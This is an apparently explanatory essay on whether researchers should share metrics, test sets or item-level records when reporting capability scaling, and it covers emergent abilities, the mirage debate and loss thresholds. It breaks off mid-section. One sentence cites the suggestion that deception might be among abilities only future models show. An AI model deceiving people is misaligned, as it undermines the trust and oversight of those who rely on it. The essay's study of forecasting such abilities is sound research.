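# Should AI researchers standardise their metrics and test sets when they report how capabilities scale?

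## How a capability-scaling result is made, and where researchers choose

Capability scaling is the change in what AI models can do as developers make them larger, use more computation to train them, or replace them with newer ones. Most of the research concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. A study of capability scaling usually produces a scaling curve, which plots a score against model size, training compute (the computation used in training), training loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) or release date. The score depends on a test set, the questions or tasks the model attempts, and on a metric, the rule that turns the model's outputs into a number. Researchers call a published test set and its metric a benchmark.

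Developers use capability-scaling results to track progress, and regulators use them to judge risk. No general rule governs how to produce these results, and teams use different methods. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues drew on three years of maintaining a popular program for testing language models and called on the field to create reporting standards. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a draft of voluntary practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and asked for comments. In July nine countries and the European Union published a guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It is harder to decide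 whether researchers should go further and adopt the same metrics and test sets, partly because "standardise" covers several proposals.

### From a model to a point on a curve

Arithmetic is a convenient example. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and tested, among other things, whether it could add.

The researchers began with eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to 175 billion in the largest, GPT-3. All eight were trained on the same quantity of text, which makes the comparison cleaner than one between models from different companies, where size, data and method vary together. But the second-largest model has 13 billion parameters, so the researchers had no measurements between 13 billion and 175 billion, a more than thirteenfold range, and any line drawn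 across that gap on a chart is a guess.

To build the test set for two-digit addition, the researchers then drew pairs of whole numbers below 100 at random and generated 2,000 questions of the form "What is 48 plus 76?" They did much the same for nine other arithmetic tasks and gave every model the same questions. They were free to choose the number of digits, the mix of operations and the number of questions.

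Researchers choose what goes in the prompt, the full text that the model has to continue. They can give the question alone or put solved examples before it, and this can change the score a lot. On four-digit addition, GPT-3 answered 4% of questions correctly with no examples, 14% with one and 25.5% with several. Researchers also choose the prompt's wording and format. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a testing standard for language models, specifies details as small as whether a question begins with "Question:" or "Q:" and whether a space precedes the letter of each answer option.

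The model then produces an output one token, meaning a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule selects one. The simplest rule always takes the most probable token, but Brown and colleagues instead kept four candidate continuations at each step. On multiple-choice tests, researchers often compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options instead of having it generate an answer. This puts long options at a disadvantage, because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole option. Gu and colleagues describe four conventions for handling this. Researchers can leave the probability unadjusted, divide its logarithm by the number of tokens, divide its logarithm by the number of characters, or compare the probability with that of the same answer when the question is removed.

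A model's score on the addition test was the share of its 2,000 answers that were exactly correct. Researchers have more choice in how to average scores when a test has many parts. On MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, they can average over all the questions or average the 57 subject scores. Biderman and colleagues report that the two results differ by several percentage points.

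Finally, researchers choose how to plot the scores, and their choice of horizontal axis can change where the points fall. Brown and colleagues used model size, and accuracy on two-digit addition rose from about 50% for the 13-billion-parameter model to 100% for GPT-3. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) mostly used training compute, and cautioned that no single quantity captures scale. For example, Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as Gopher but took a similar amount of compute to train, so the two models are close together when plotted by compute and far apart when plotted by parameters.

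Many of these decisions go unrecorded when a result is entered in a database. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, gathered more than 56,000 results and described each by five values: the model family, the number of parameters, the task, the number of solved examples in the prompt, and the score. In one entry, a 3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model scored 0.48 on the task strategy_qa with no solved examples. The five values do not include the wording of the prompt, the decoding rule or the metric used to compute the 0.48.

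### One wrong answer under different metrics

Researchers choose the metric. In an invented example, a model has to answer "What is 48 plus 76?" and the digits of 124 are three separate tokens. The model gives the correct digits probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. It gives 0.4 to 5 as the last digit, so if it always picks the most probable token, it writes 125.

An all-or-nothing metric gives each answer 1 or 0. Exact match, the usual example, gives 125 a 0.

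A partial-credit metric gives an incomplete or partly wrong answer some of the marks. Researchers who use one also have to choose how to award those marks. If the correct answer is 124 and the metric counts correct digits, 125 and 224 both earn two thirds, although 125 is off by 1 and 224 is off by 100. A metric based on distance from 124 would give 125 the higher score.

A continuous metric is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns, so a small change in them changes the score slightly. One such metric is the probability of the whole correct answer, here 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216. Another is cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. For the correct answer it is −(ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.3) / 3, or about 0.51, and a perfect model would have a loss of 0. Researchers often report its exponential, perplexity, which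 is about 1.67 here and is a candidate for a metric that all developers would share. Lower values are better for both loss and perplexity.

Now suppose a slightly larger model raises the probability of the final 4 from 0.3 to 0.35 and leaves everything else unchanged. The digit 5 is still more likely than 4, so the larger model also writes 125.

| Metric | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
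| Exact match (all-or-nothing) | 0 | 0 |
| Share of digits correct (partial credit) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Probability of the correct answer (continuous) | 0.216 | 0.252 |
| Cross-entropy loss (continuous, lower is better) | 0.51 | 0.46 |

Only the continuous metrics show the improvement. Exact match stays at 0 on this question until the model gives 4 a higher probability than 5, then goes straight to 1. This is the basis of the finding that the choice of metric can create apparent jumps in a scaling curve.

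### Emergent abilities and why planners care about them

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it simply by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Such an ability appears as a jump on a scaling curve, where performance stays near random guessing up to some threshold of scale and then climbs well above it.

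The definition is about abilities, but researchers observe only scores. Whether an ability counts as absent from a small model therefore depends on whether the metric can detect a weak form of it, and on which smaller and larger models exist.

Many of the examples in that paper come from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 language-model tests on subjects from linguistics and mathematics to social bias and software development. Ye and colleagues write that it is meant to probe what language models can do and to extrapolate to what later ones will do.

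Sharp, unpredicted gains matter for safety because much of the preparation has to happen before the model exists. If a dangerous ability grows steadily across small models, a developer can estimate when it will become serious and have tests and safeguards ready by then. If it appears all at once, the developer may first see it in the finished model. Wei and colleagues suggest that deception or the production of harmful content might be among the behaviours that only future models show. Governments face the same problem indirectly, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that without well-designed evaluations, governments risk relying on incomplete, misleading or selectively reported information.

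A planner's response to a jump in capability should depend on its cause. When an ability really does arrive suddenly, tests of small models give little warning, so a wide margin of safety is sensible. But if the ability grew steadily and an all-or-nothing metric hid the growth, a different metric would have given warning.

### What "standardise" can mean

One proposal is a common metric, under which researchers would all score answers by the same rule but still choose their own questions. For example, they could all publish cross-entropy loss beside exact match. However, many companies let outsiders use their models only through an interface that does not return token probabilities, as Biderman and colleagues point out. Without those probabilities, outsiders cannot compute a continuous metric like cross-entropy loss.

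A common test requires researchers to use the same questions under the same settings. OLMES, by Gu and colleagues, is one such standard for ten multiple-choice benchmarks. It fixes the prompt format, supplies five hand-picked examples for each task, prescribes how to adjust the probabilities of long answers, and cuts most of the larger test sets to a sample of 1,000 questions. NIST has launched a testing programme with a similar aim. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it keeps the test data away from the models until the test.

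The remaining proposal is a common record. Researchers would choose their own metrics and tests but publish the same minimum information about them, together with item-level results, meaning the model's output and score for every question. This is needed because scores for the same model can differ with the testing software. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) note that published MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B include both 63.7 and 48.8 for this reason. They propose a shared file format with fields for who ran the test, how they accessed the model, what settings they used and what type of metric produced the score, plus an optional file of item-level results. The format accepts incomplete entries, because they think a strict one would exclude most existing results, and it keeps conflicting scores side by side.

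*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) builds on that format so that a reader can trace a headline number to its origin. For example, the 0.994 in "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" is the accuracy from one publisher's run on the advanced-mathematics portion of MATH-500, a version of MATH.

Item-level results are the more demanding part of a common record. In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), researchers from Johns Hopkins University, Stanford University and elsewhere argue that releasing them should be the default wherever law and ethics allow, because an average cannot reveal faulty questions or show what a test actually measures. The lack of item-level results already limits research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many benchmarks in one statistical model but had to use average scores, because item-level results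 for many of them are not public. As a result, arbitrarily splitting a benchmark into two halves would roughly double its weight in the model, even though no answers had changed.

A person can support any one of these proposals and reject the others. Someone who forecasts the abilities of future models may want cross-entropy loss, while a company choosing a tool to do its accounts may care only whether the accounts come out right; they need not share a metric, but each could use the other's item-level results. Publishing full outputs even weakens the case for a common metric somewhat, because a reader who has the outputs can score them again by another rule. (The reader still cannot compute a continuous metric unless the record includes the probabilities.)

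The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science takes an intermediate position. It advises that scoring criteria and graders should always be the same for the models being compared, but that how strict the rules are for prompts and settings should depend on the test's purpose. Identical prompts suit a test of how well a particular prompt works, but they can mislead a tester who wants to know the most that a model can do, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another.

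When researchers publish a plot of AI capability against model size, training compute, training loss or release date, should they all (a) use the same metric, (b) use the same test set under the same settings, or (c) publish the same minimum information and item-level results? Does the answer differ between the three?

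## How the scoring rule changes the shape of a scaling curve

Exact match can hide small improvements. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this effect, repeated across a test set, can account for many of the jumps that other researchers had taken for emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match on long answers may make gradual gains look sudden, though they considered this at best an incomplete explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues expressed the effect in formulas and tested their predictions.

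### From a smooth loss to a late rise in the score

Take a family of models that differ only in N, their number of parameters. Many studies have found that cross-entropy loss falls smoothly as models grow, roughly as a power law:

loss = (N / c)^α

The constant c is positive and the exponent α is negative. Increasing N by a given factor therefore always cuts the loss by the same proportion. If α is −0.5, for example, a model four times as large has half the loss. Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration, and another smooth, steady fall in loss would also work.

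The next step undoes the logarithm in the loss, which recovers the probability that the model gives to the correct token:

p = exp(−loss)

If a model samples tokens in proportion to its probabilities, it writes the correct token with probability p, the probability it assigns to that token. Estimating p from the loss assumes that all tokens are equally hard, because the loss is an average over many tokens.

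Now suppose that the correct answer is L tokens long and the metric is exact match. If success on one token is independent of success on the others, the chance of a perfect answer is p multiplied by itself L times:

exact match ≈ p^L

Token edit distance is a partial-credit alternative. It is the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one, so lower is better. When the answer has the right length and no tokens are out of place, this is simply the number of wrong tokens, which on average is

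token edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

(An appendix to the paper misprints this as L(1 − ε), where ε is the chance of an error. It should be Lε.)

The table follows a family with α = −0.5, a value picked for illustration, on answers five tokens long.

| Model size (smallest = 1) | Loss | p | Exact match, p^5 | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 0.2 | 0.0003 | 4 |
| 5.4 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
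| 52 | 0.22 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 230 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 980 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| 26,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Increasing model size from 1 to 5.4 removes 1.5 wrong tokens per answer, but exact match barely rises above zero. The increase from 5.4 to 52 removes another 1.5, and exact match climbs by 30 percentage points. Someone who saw only the exact-match column might conclude that the two smallest models could not do the task at all.

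The formula also shows that exact match changes the curve less than people sometimes suppose. The exact-match score is exp(−L(N/c)^α), which equals the single-token success rate of a model smaller by a factor of L^(1/|α|). For the five-token answers in the table, that factor is 25. On a chart with a logarithmic size axis, the exact-match curve is the single-token curve moved to the right, with the same steepness. Longer answers move it further. The rise in the table is gradual, with exact match going from 3% to 77% over a 180-fold increase in size.

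It takes another factor to make the delayed rise look like a jump, and Schaeffer and colleagues name two candidates: a test set too small to register the low scores of small models, and too few large models. When they ran their experiments, outsiders could use four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. Starting from the second row of the table, a 26-fold increase would take exact match from 3% to 51% with no data point in between.

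### Two options and a threshold

Multiple-choice questions produce jumps for a different reason, since the model doesn't have to get a string of tokens right. BIG-Bench's multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, the grade goes from 0 to 1 when the probability of the correct one passes 0.5.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging probability forecasts, is a continuous alternative. For a question with two possible outcomes, it simplifies to (1 − p)², where p is the probability assigned to the correct outcome, and a perfect score is zero.

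| Probability on the correct option | Multiple-choice grade | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.04 |

When the probability the model gives the correct answer rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the grade goes from its minimum to its maximum, while the Brier score changes by 0.02. The grade then stays the same as the probability rises from 0.55 to 0.80, even though the model improves far more over that range.

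*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves in general that a score with a threshold can jump even if the underlying quantity changes only slightly from each model to the next. The proof does not establish whether that quantity was smooth in any real case. Researchers have to score the same outputs in another way to find out.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

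Schaeffer and colleagues asked each of the four available GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and to add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. They collected answers with the model always choosing its most probable token, and also with it sampling at random. Then they scored the same answers by both exact match and token edit distance.

As models grew, performance on targets of four or five digits jumped under exact match but improved steadily under token edit distance. The effect of answer length also fitted the formulas. As targets grew from one digit to five, exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically, as p^L does, and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length. When the researchers generated more questions, they found that even the smallest models scored above chance under exact match.

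Because the answers did not change between the two scorings, the difference in shape must come from the metric. This is strong evidence that exact match can make an ability appear to be missing. It is weaker evidence that arithmetic improved smoothly, because there are only four points, with a 26-fold gap before the last, and the curve could bend between them. Forecasting the largest model's score from the three smaller ones would have tested predictability directly, but the researchers did not do this.

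Edit distance also counts surplus tokens as errors, so a model can improve its score by learning to stop after the right number of digits, even if it gets no better at addition. This could account for some of the early progress.

### Counting jumps in BIG-Bench

Outsiders could not query most of the other models reported to have emergent abilities, so Schaeffer and colleagues used those models' published results on BIG-Bench. They reasoned that jumps caused by the models should appear under every reasonable metric, while jumps caused by the scoring should cluster under a few.

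They first looked for jumps automatically, using a measure that the BIG-Bench project originally called "breakthroughness". *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) restates it under that name. The measure divides the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a model family by the typical change in score between neighbouring sizes, calculated as the square root of the median squared change. The result is negative if the model with the lowest score is larger than the model with the highest.

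Suppose five models score 2, 3, 4, 5 and 50%. The range is 48 points and the median step is 1 point, so breakthroughness, the range divided by the median step, is 48. If they instead score 2, 14, 26, 38 and 50%, the range is the same but the median step is 12 points, so breakthroughness is 4. The first figure is so high because the single large step doesn't raise the median. BIG-Bench's companion measure, linearity, divides the range by the root-mean-square step instead, and gives about 2 for the jump and 4 for the steady climb.

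At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics had high breakthroughness on any task. But this measure tends to be higher for all-or-nothing metrics. Under exact match, several small models often all score exactly 0, so most of the steps are 0 and the division produces a very large number, even when the largest model has gained only a point or two. Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that a high value only suggests emergence, and checked the result against Jason Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent abilities. On that list, jumps appeared under four of the 39 metrics, and more than 92% of cases used multiple-choice grade or exact match.

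BIG-Bench does not use its 39 metrics equally often, so the concentration of jumps under two of them is less striking than it sounds. Several of the metrics measure gender bias and would make no sense for arithmetic. If most tasks use exact match or multiple choice, most jumps will appear under those two metrics, whatever causes them.

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) provides a rough base rate for these metrics. It narrowed BIG-Bench to 67 tasks by dropping, among others, those with several sub-tasks, fewer than 150 examples or no human baseline. Of the 67, 57 (85%) used multiple choice or exact match. The dropped tasks may well differ, and Schaeffer and colleagues counted combinations of task, metric and model family rather than tasks, so their 92% is not exactly comparable. Even so, 92% against a background of about 85% is only slight evidence that these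 metrics cause jumps. A better test would compare the share of curves that jump under each metric.

The labels were also a matter of judgement. Two members of Wei's team sorted 210 tasks by hand for their own survey of BIG-Bench, and they acknowledged that what counts as "near-random" performance is subjective.

Partial credit does not guarantee a smooth curve either. One of the five metrics with high breakthroughness was ROUGE-L-Sum, which gives credit for word sequences that a text shares with reference texts. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, it fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. BLEU, a machine translation metric, multiplies the match rates for sequences of one, two, three and four words, so a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. For example, the three-word output "hello there general" scores 0 even against an identical reference, because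 it contains no four-word sequence. These properties of ROUGE and BLEU weaken one objection to the mirage argument, which is that scores on three text-generation tasks cited by Wei and colleagues jump under BLEU, ROUGE and a similar metric as well as under exact match.

### Rescoring LaMDA

A fairer comparison keeps the task and the models fixed and changes only the metric. BIG-Bench had published the outputs of LaMDA, a family of Google language models, so Schaeffer and colleagues could make this comparison without access to the models. They picked the tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped, and found that the jumps disappeared when they computed the Brier score for the same tasks.

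This test avoids the base-rate problem and draws on a family with many more sizes than GPT-3. Wei and colleagues list 13 LaMDA models, from 2.1 million to 137 billion parameters. The result also matches what Wei and colleagues themselves found on six BIG-Bench tasks. LaMDA models with up to about 27 billion parameters scored close to random on all six, yet their cross-entropy loss on the correct answers improved with scale. On three of the tasks, however, the loss curve also bent where the score began to rise sharply.

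However, some tasks chosen because they jumped under one metric will have jumped only because of noise, and those jumps would tend to vanish under a second metric even if neither metric distorted anything. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves warn about the wider problem of multiple comparisons. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and results for about ten model families, which allows some 88,000 combinations (the paper says about a million, which is an arithmetical slip). Nobody drew that many curves, because most metrics suit only some tasks. But if noise made one curve in a thousand look like a jump, 88,000 curves would contain about 88 false discoveries. Some of the tests are small enough to make this a real danger. One of the six tasks that Wei and colleagues examined has 32 questions.

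### Jumps made to order

If a metric can create a jump, researchers should be able to produce one in any field. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with neural networks that process images, because they knew of no reports of abrupt jumps in that field.

Researchers trained a series of small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on a standard collection of photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a metric that counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff. With some cutoffs, the larger networks seemed to gain the ability to reconstruct images suddenly.

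Two further experiments used handwriting. In one, transformers (the type of network behind most language models) classified characters, and their accuracy on single characters rose steadily with size. When the researchers gave credit only if every character in a short sequence was right, the curve resembled a published jump on MMLU. In the other, a family of older image-recognition networks classified digits. Requiring a whole set of digits to be right also produced a jump, especially when the researchers plotted only a few network sizes.

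These experiments show that a strict metric alone can make a smooth improvement look abrupt, but they cannot establish that the published jumps in language models arose this way. The researchers knew in advance that the underlying improvement was smooth, and for the autoencoders they looked for cutoffs that would hide it.

### When errors come together

The formula p^L assumes that a model's errors on different tokens are independent and equally likely. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the errors are not independent, and in an appendix that the error rate varies from token to token. They keep both assumptions because the resulting curves look like the published ones.

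Dependence between errors can change exact-match scores a lot. Suppose a model gets 80% of tokens right in five-token answers. If its errors are independent, 33% of its answers are perfect. If each answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, 80% are perfect, and exact match rises in direct proportion to per-token accuracy. The more errors cluster in the same answers, the less exact match distorts the scaling curve, and the less of a jump researchers can attribute to it.

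Errors probably do cluster. The mathematical analysis in *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) suggests that errors on different output tokens are correlated, and the paper gives the formula for independent errors only as the naive prediction. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) collects evidence that a few tokens decide whether an answer succeeds. In one measurement it cites, 9% of the tokens in ordinary text counted as key. Models' perplexity on those tokens had a correlation of −0.96 with their performance on tasks, while perplexity on the other tokens had almost no correlation with it.

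If only some tokens matter, L in the formula should be the number of key tokens rather than the length of the answer. A model with a 1% chance of error on each token writes a perfect 100-token answer 37% of the time, but 91% of the time if only nine of the tokens can go wrong. The first step of the derivation also becomes less reliable, because the average loss can keep falling on tokens that don't affect whether the answer is right.

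p^L seems to be a fair approximation for short sums, since GPT-3's accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the number of digits. It is less reliable for long written answers, where a model can phrase most of the text in many acceptable ways.

### Why averages do not usually jump

The multiple-choice argument has a different gap. It explains why the grade on a single question flips, but a benchmark score is an average over many questions. If those questions flip at different model sizes, the average climbs gradually. The score jumps only if many questions cross the threshold at about the same size.

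Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes a benchmark score as the share of a hidden, continuous score's distribution that lies above a threshold. Suppose that a model's probability for the correct option follows a bell curve across questions, and that its average rises from 0.45 to 0.55 as the model grows. If the standard deviation is 0.02, accuracy on two-option questions rises from about 1% to 99%, but if it is 0.2, accuracy rises only from 40% to 60%. The average Brier score improves by 0.1 in both cases.

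So a jump is most likely on a test whose questions are nearly alike, such as sums with a fixed number of digits. On a broad exam it needs another explanation, often a wide gap between the model sizes tested. Wei and colleagues report a jump on MMLU, whose subjects range from law to abstract algebra. The jump falls between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters for the Chinchilla family, and between 7 billion and 280 billion for the Gopher family. No model was tested in between, so a gradual climb would look the same.

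Mixing easy and hard questions can also create a jump that neither group shows. Zhao describes a test on which larger models get worse or stop improving on the easy questions while they improve on the hard ones. For example, if three successive models score 60, 50 and 50% on the easy half and 10, 20 and 40% on the hard half, their averages are 35, 35 and 45%. The average stalls and then jumps, even though performance on the hard half rises throughout. Zhao recommends looking at results by difficulty and using a continuous score where possible before claiming that an ability has emerged.

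*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) argues that two models can look almost tied on a test made up mostly of easy questions and clearly different on one with more hard questions. A gain confined to a narrow band of difficulty may hardly show if the test has few questions in that band. So even if two teams both report Brier scores, their scaling curves for the same models can have different shapes if one team's questions are all of similar difficulty and the other's vary widely. To compare the shapes, the teams also need the same test set, or at least item-level results from which they can estimate how hard each question is.

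### Smooth is not the same as predictable

Emergent abilities are supposed to be unpredictable as well as sudden, and removing the jump from a curve does not by itself make the curve easy to predict.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined how scoring rules affect scaling curves, using five families of openly available models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the models' scores tracked training compute at each stage of the calculation that turns raw probabilities into accuracy.

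The researchers started with the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, this correlated with compute at above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. They then rescaled the probabilities so that those of the listed options added up to 1, which benchmarks do because only those options count. The share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 fell to 40%. Converting the result into a Brier score made little difference, but scoring each answer as right or wrong reduced the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

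Accuracy and the Brier score are hard to predict on multiple-choice questions because they depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options, as well as the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. The Brier score, which here is the sum of the squared errors on all four options, is 0.48 in the first case and 0.72 in the second. To predict either metric, a forecaster has to know how the probabilities of the wrong options will change with scale, and these vary by orders of magnitude between models that give the correct answer the same probability. Averaging over many questions does not cancel out this variation, because a shift between two wrong options matters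 only when one of them has a probability close to that of the correct answer.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues conclude that the Brier score can remove apparent jumps but is not enough to restore predictability. This qualifies the 2023 paper, which described performance under continuous metrics as both smooth and predictable. It also makes "use a continuous metric" too vague to serve as a standard. The log-probability of the correct answer tracks compute best, but it leaves out the competing options, so it is less useful for predicting which one the model will choose. The Brier score includes those options, which makes it harder to forecast.

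### How far the authors take the argument

In their May 2023 preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the NeurIPS conference version later that year, they wrote that it was "possibly responsible for some" of them. In both versions, they state that nothing in the paper should be read as claiming that large language models cannot have emergent abilities.

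They think that continuous metrics, and metrics that count errors, such as edit distance, are probably better for forecasting how performance will scale. Researchers who prefer an all-or-nothing metric may need a lot of test data to see what small models can do. They do not ask everyone to use the same metric, and accept that the best choice arguably depends on what people value in an answer. They knew of no study of whether people judge answers by degrees or only by whether an answer meets some threshold.

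"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" criticises the lack of public model outputs. The paper could rescore LaMDA because that model's answers were public, but it could not rescore PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, three other families with reported jumps. If the developers of those models had published item-level results with probabilities, outsiders could have applied the Brier score to every disputed multiple-choice task, whatever metric the developers had used. On this evidence, there is a stronger case for a common record of results than for a common metric.

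In the published version, Schaeffer and colleagues also accept that some abilities might appear abruptly for reasons that researchers have proposed, while others only seem to because of the metric. One proposal is that the power law itself has breaks, at which performance starts to follow a new trend. Another is that models learn skills in separate chunks, and that a task becomes possible only once a model has all the chunks it needs.

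## Jumps that remain under continuous metrics

Several groups have since tested whether jumps remain under a continuous metric, and on some tasks they do. How a planner should interpret such a jump depends on whether anyone could have predicted it, which is a different question from how sudden it is.

### Sharp gains and surprising gains

A gain is sharp if the score rises a lot over a small increase in scale, and unpredictable if nobody could have forecast it from smaller models. Sharpness depends only on the curve, but predictability also depends on what forecasters have measured and which methods they have. A better forecasting method can therefore make a gain predictable without changing the curve.

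The table shows an invented example with two tasks and five models, each ten times as large as the last. Task A needs a 50-token answer and uses exact match, and errors on different tokens are independent.

| Model | Task A, tokens correct | Task A, exact match | Task B, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 0.01% | 30% |
| 2 | 87% | 0.1% | 34% |
| 3 | 91% | 0.9% | 38% |
| 4 | 95% | 8% | 42% |
| 5 | 99% | 61% | 39% |

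Exact match on task A jumps from 8% to 61% in one step, but a forecaster could have predicted this from the share of correct tokens. That share rises by 4 points each time, so extending the trend from the first four models gives 99% for the fifth, and 0.99^50 is about 61%. Task B is harder to predict, even though its score never changes by more than 4 points between neighbouring models. A straight line through the first four scores gives 46% for the fifth model, which scores 39%. Such errors can add up. If a score of 42% can move by up to 4 points in either direction at each step, it could be anywhere from 2% to 82% ten steps later.

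A planner who wants advance warning needs predictability. Sharpness still matters because it magnifies small forecasting errors. For example, if the fifth model got 97% of tokens right on task A instead of 99%, its exact-match score would be 22%.

### A tipping point in training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted scores against training loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested a saved version of each model about every 43 billion tokens. This gave them dozens of points per model, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues had four for the whole GPT-3 family.

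Scores on eight of the twelve test sets improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, the mathematics word problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), all three models did no better than chance until their training loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to climb. Models of different sizes with the same loss had nearly the same score.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The tipping point stayed where it was. They did not rescore the mathematics problems, so this evidence comes from two multiple-choice exams. MMLU has more than 14,000 questions, so the flat stretch was unlikely to be a gain too small for the test to detect.

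The Brier score did improve somewhat before the tipping point, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the task. On a four-option exam, a model that always puts all its probability on option A is right a quarter of the time. It scores 0 on those questions and 2 on the others, for an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75, which is half as high and therefore better, though neither model uses the question. Only a score below 0.75 is better than guessing, and the models did not achieve one until their loss reached the threshold.

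Cross-entropy loss on the correct answer has the same weakness. On three multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, Wei and colleagues found that larger LaMDA models gave higher log-probabilities to both correct and incorrect options. The two diverged only at the scale where accuracy rose. They explain that larger models make fewer extreme predictions. For example, a model that gives the correct one of two options a probability of 0.99 on half the questions and 0.01 on the other half has an average loss of 2.3. If it gave 0.5 every time, its loss would fall to 0.69, though it would be no better at picking the right answer.

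A reanalysis by Du and colleagues weakens one of the main results behind the mirage argument, that LaMDA's jumps disappear under the Brier score. The values Schaeffer and colleagues plotted for four BIG-Bench tasks seemed too low for an ordinary Brier score, so Du and colleagues inferred that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided it by the number of options. Guessing would then score between 0.16 and 0.25, depending on the task, and only the largest model did better. If the inference is right, much of the smooth improvement happened among models that were no better than guessing.

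The tipping point is a bend in the curve, however, and scores climb gradually after it. It is better evidence that gains can be surprising than that they are sharp, because anyone who extrapolated the flat stretch would have predicted chance performance indefinitely. Later gains may not be as surprising, since four quite different test sets had nearly the same threshold. A developer who knows that threshold, and how fast loss falls with compute, can estimate when the next model trained on the same text will pass it. Another developer cannot reuse the threshold of 2.2, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens.

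It is unclear what the models learn at the threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* attributes jumps on MMLU to models learning the multiple-choice format. But Du and colleagues found steady improvement from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, and they suspect that MMLU's questions are harder.

### The same model, trained 200 times

Scaling studies usually train one model at each size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* instead used 200 random seeds at each size to train small transformers to add long numbers. The seed sets a model's starting parameters and the order in which it sees the training data. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. One series of models had six layers and widths from 64 to 768 units, and the other had a width of 512 and between 1 and 12 layers.

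At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. To check whether exact match had created the clusters, the researchers also used a continuous error score:

error = average over all test sums of [ the largest value of −ln(p) among the tokens of the correct answer ]

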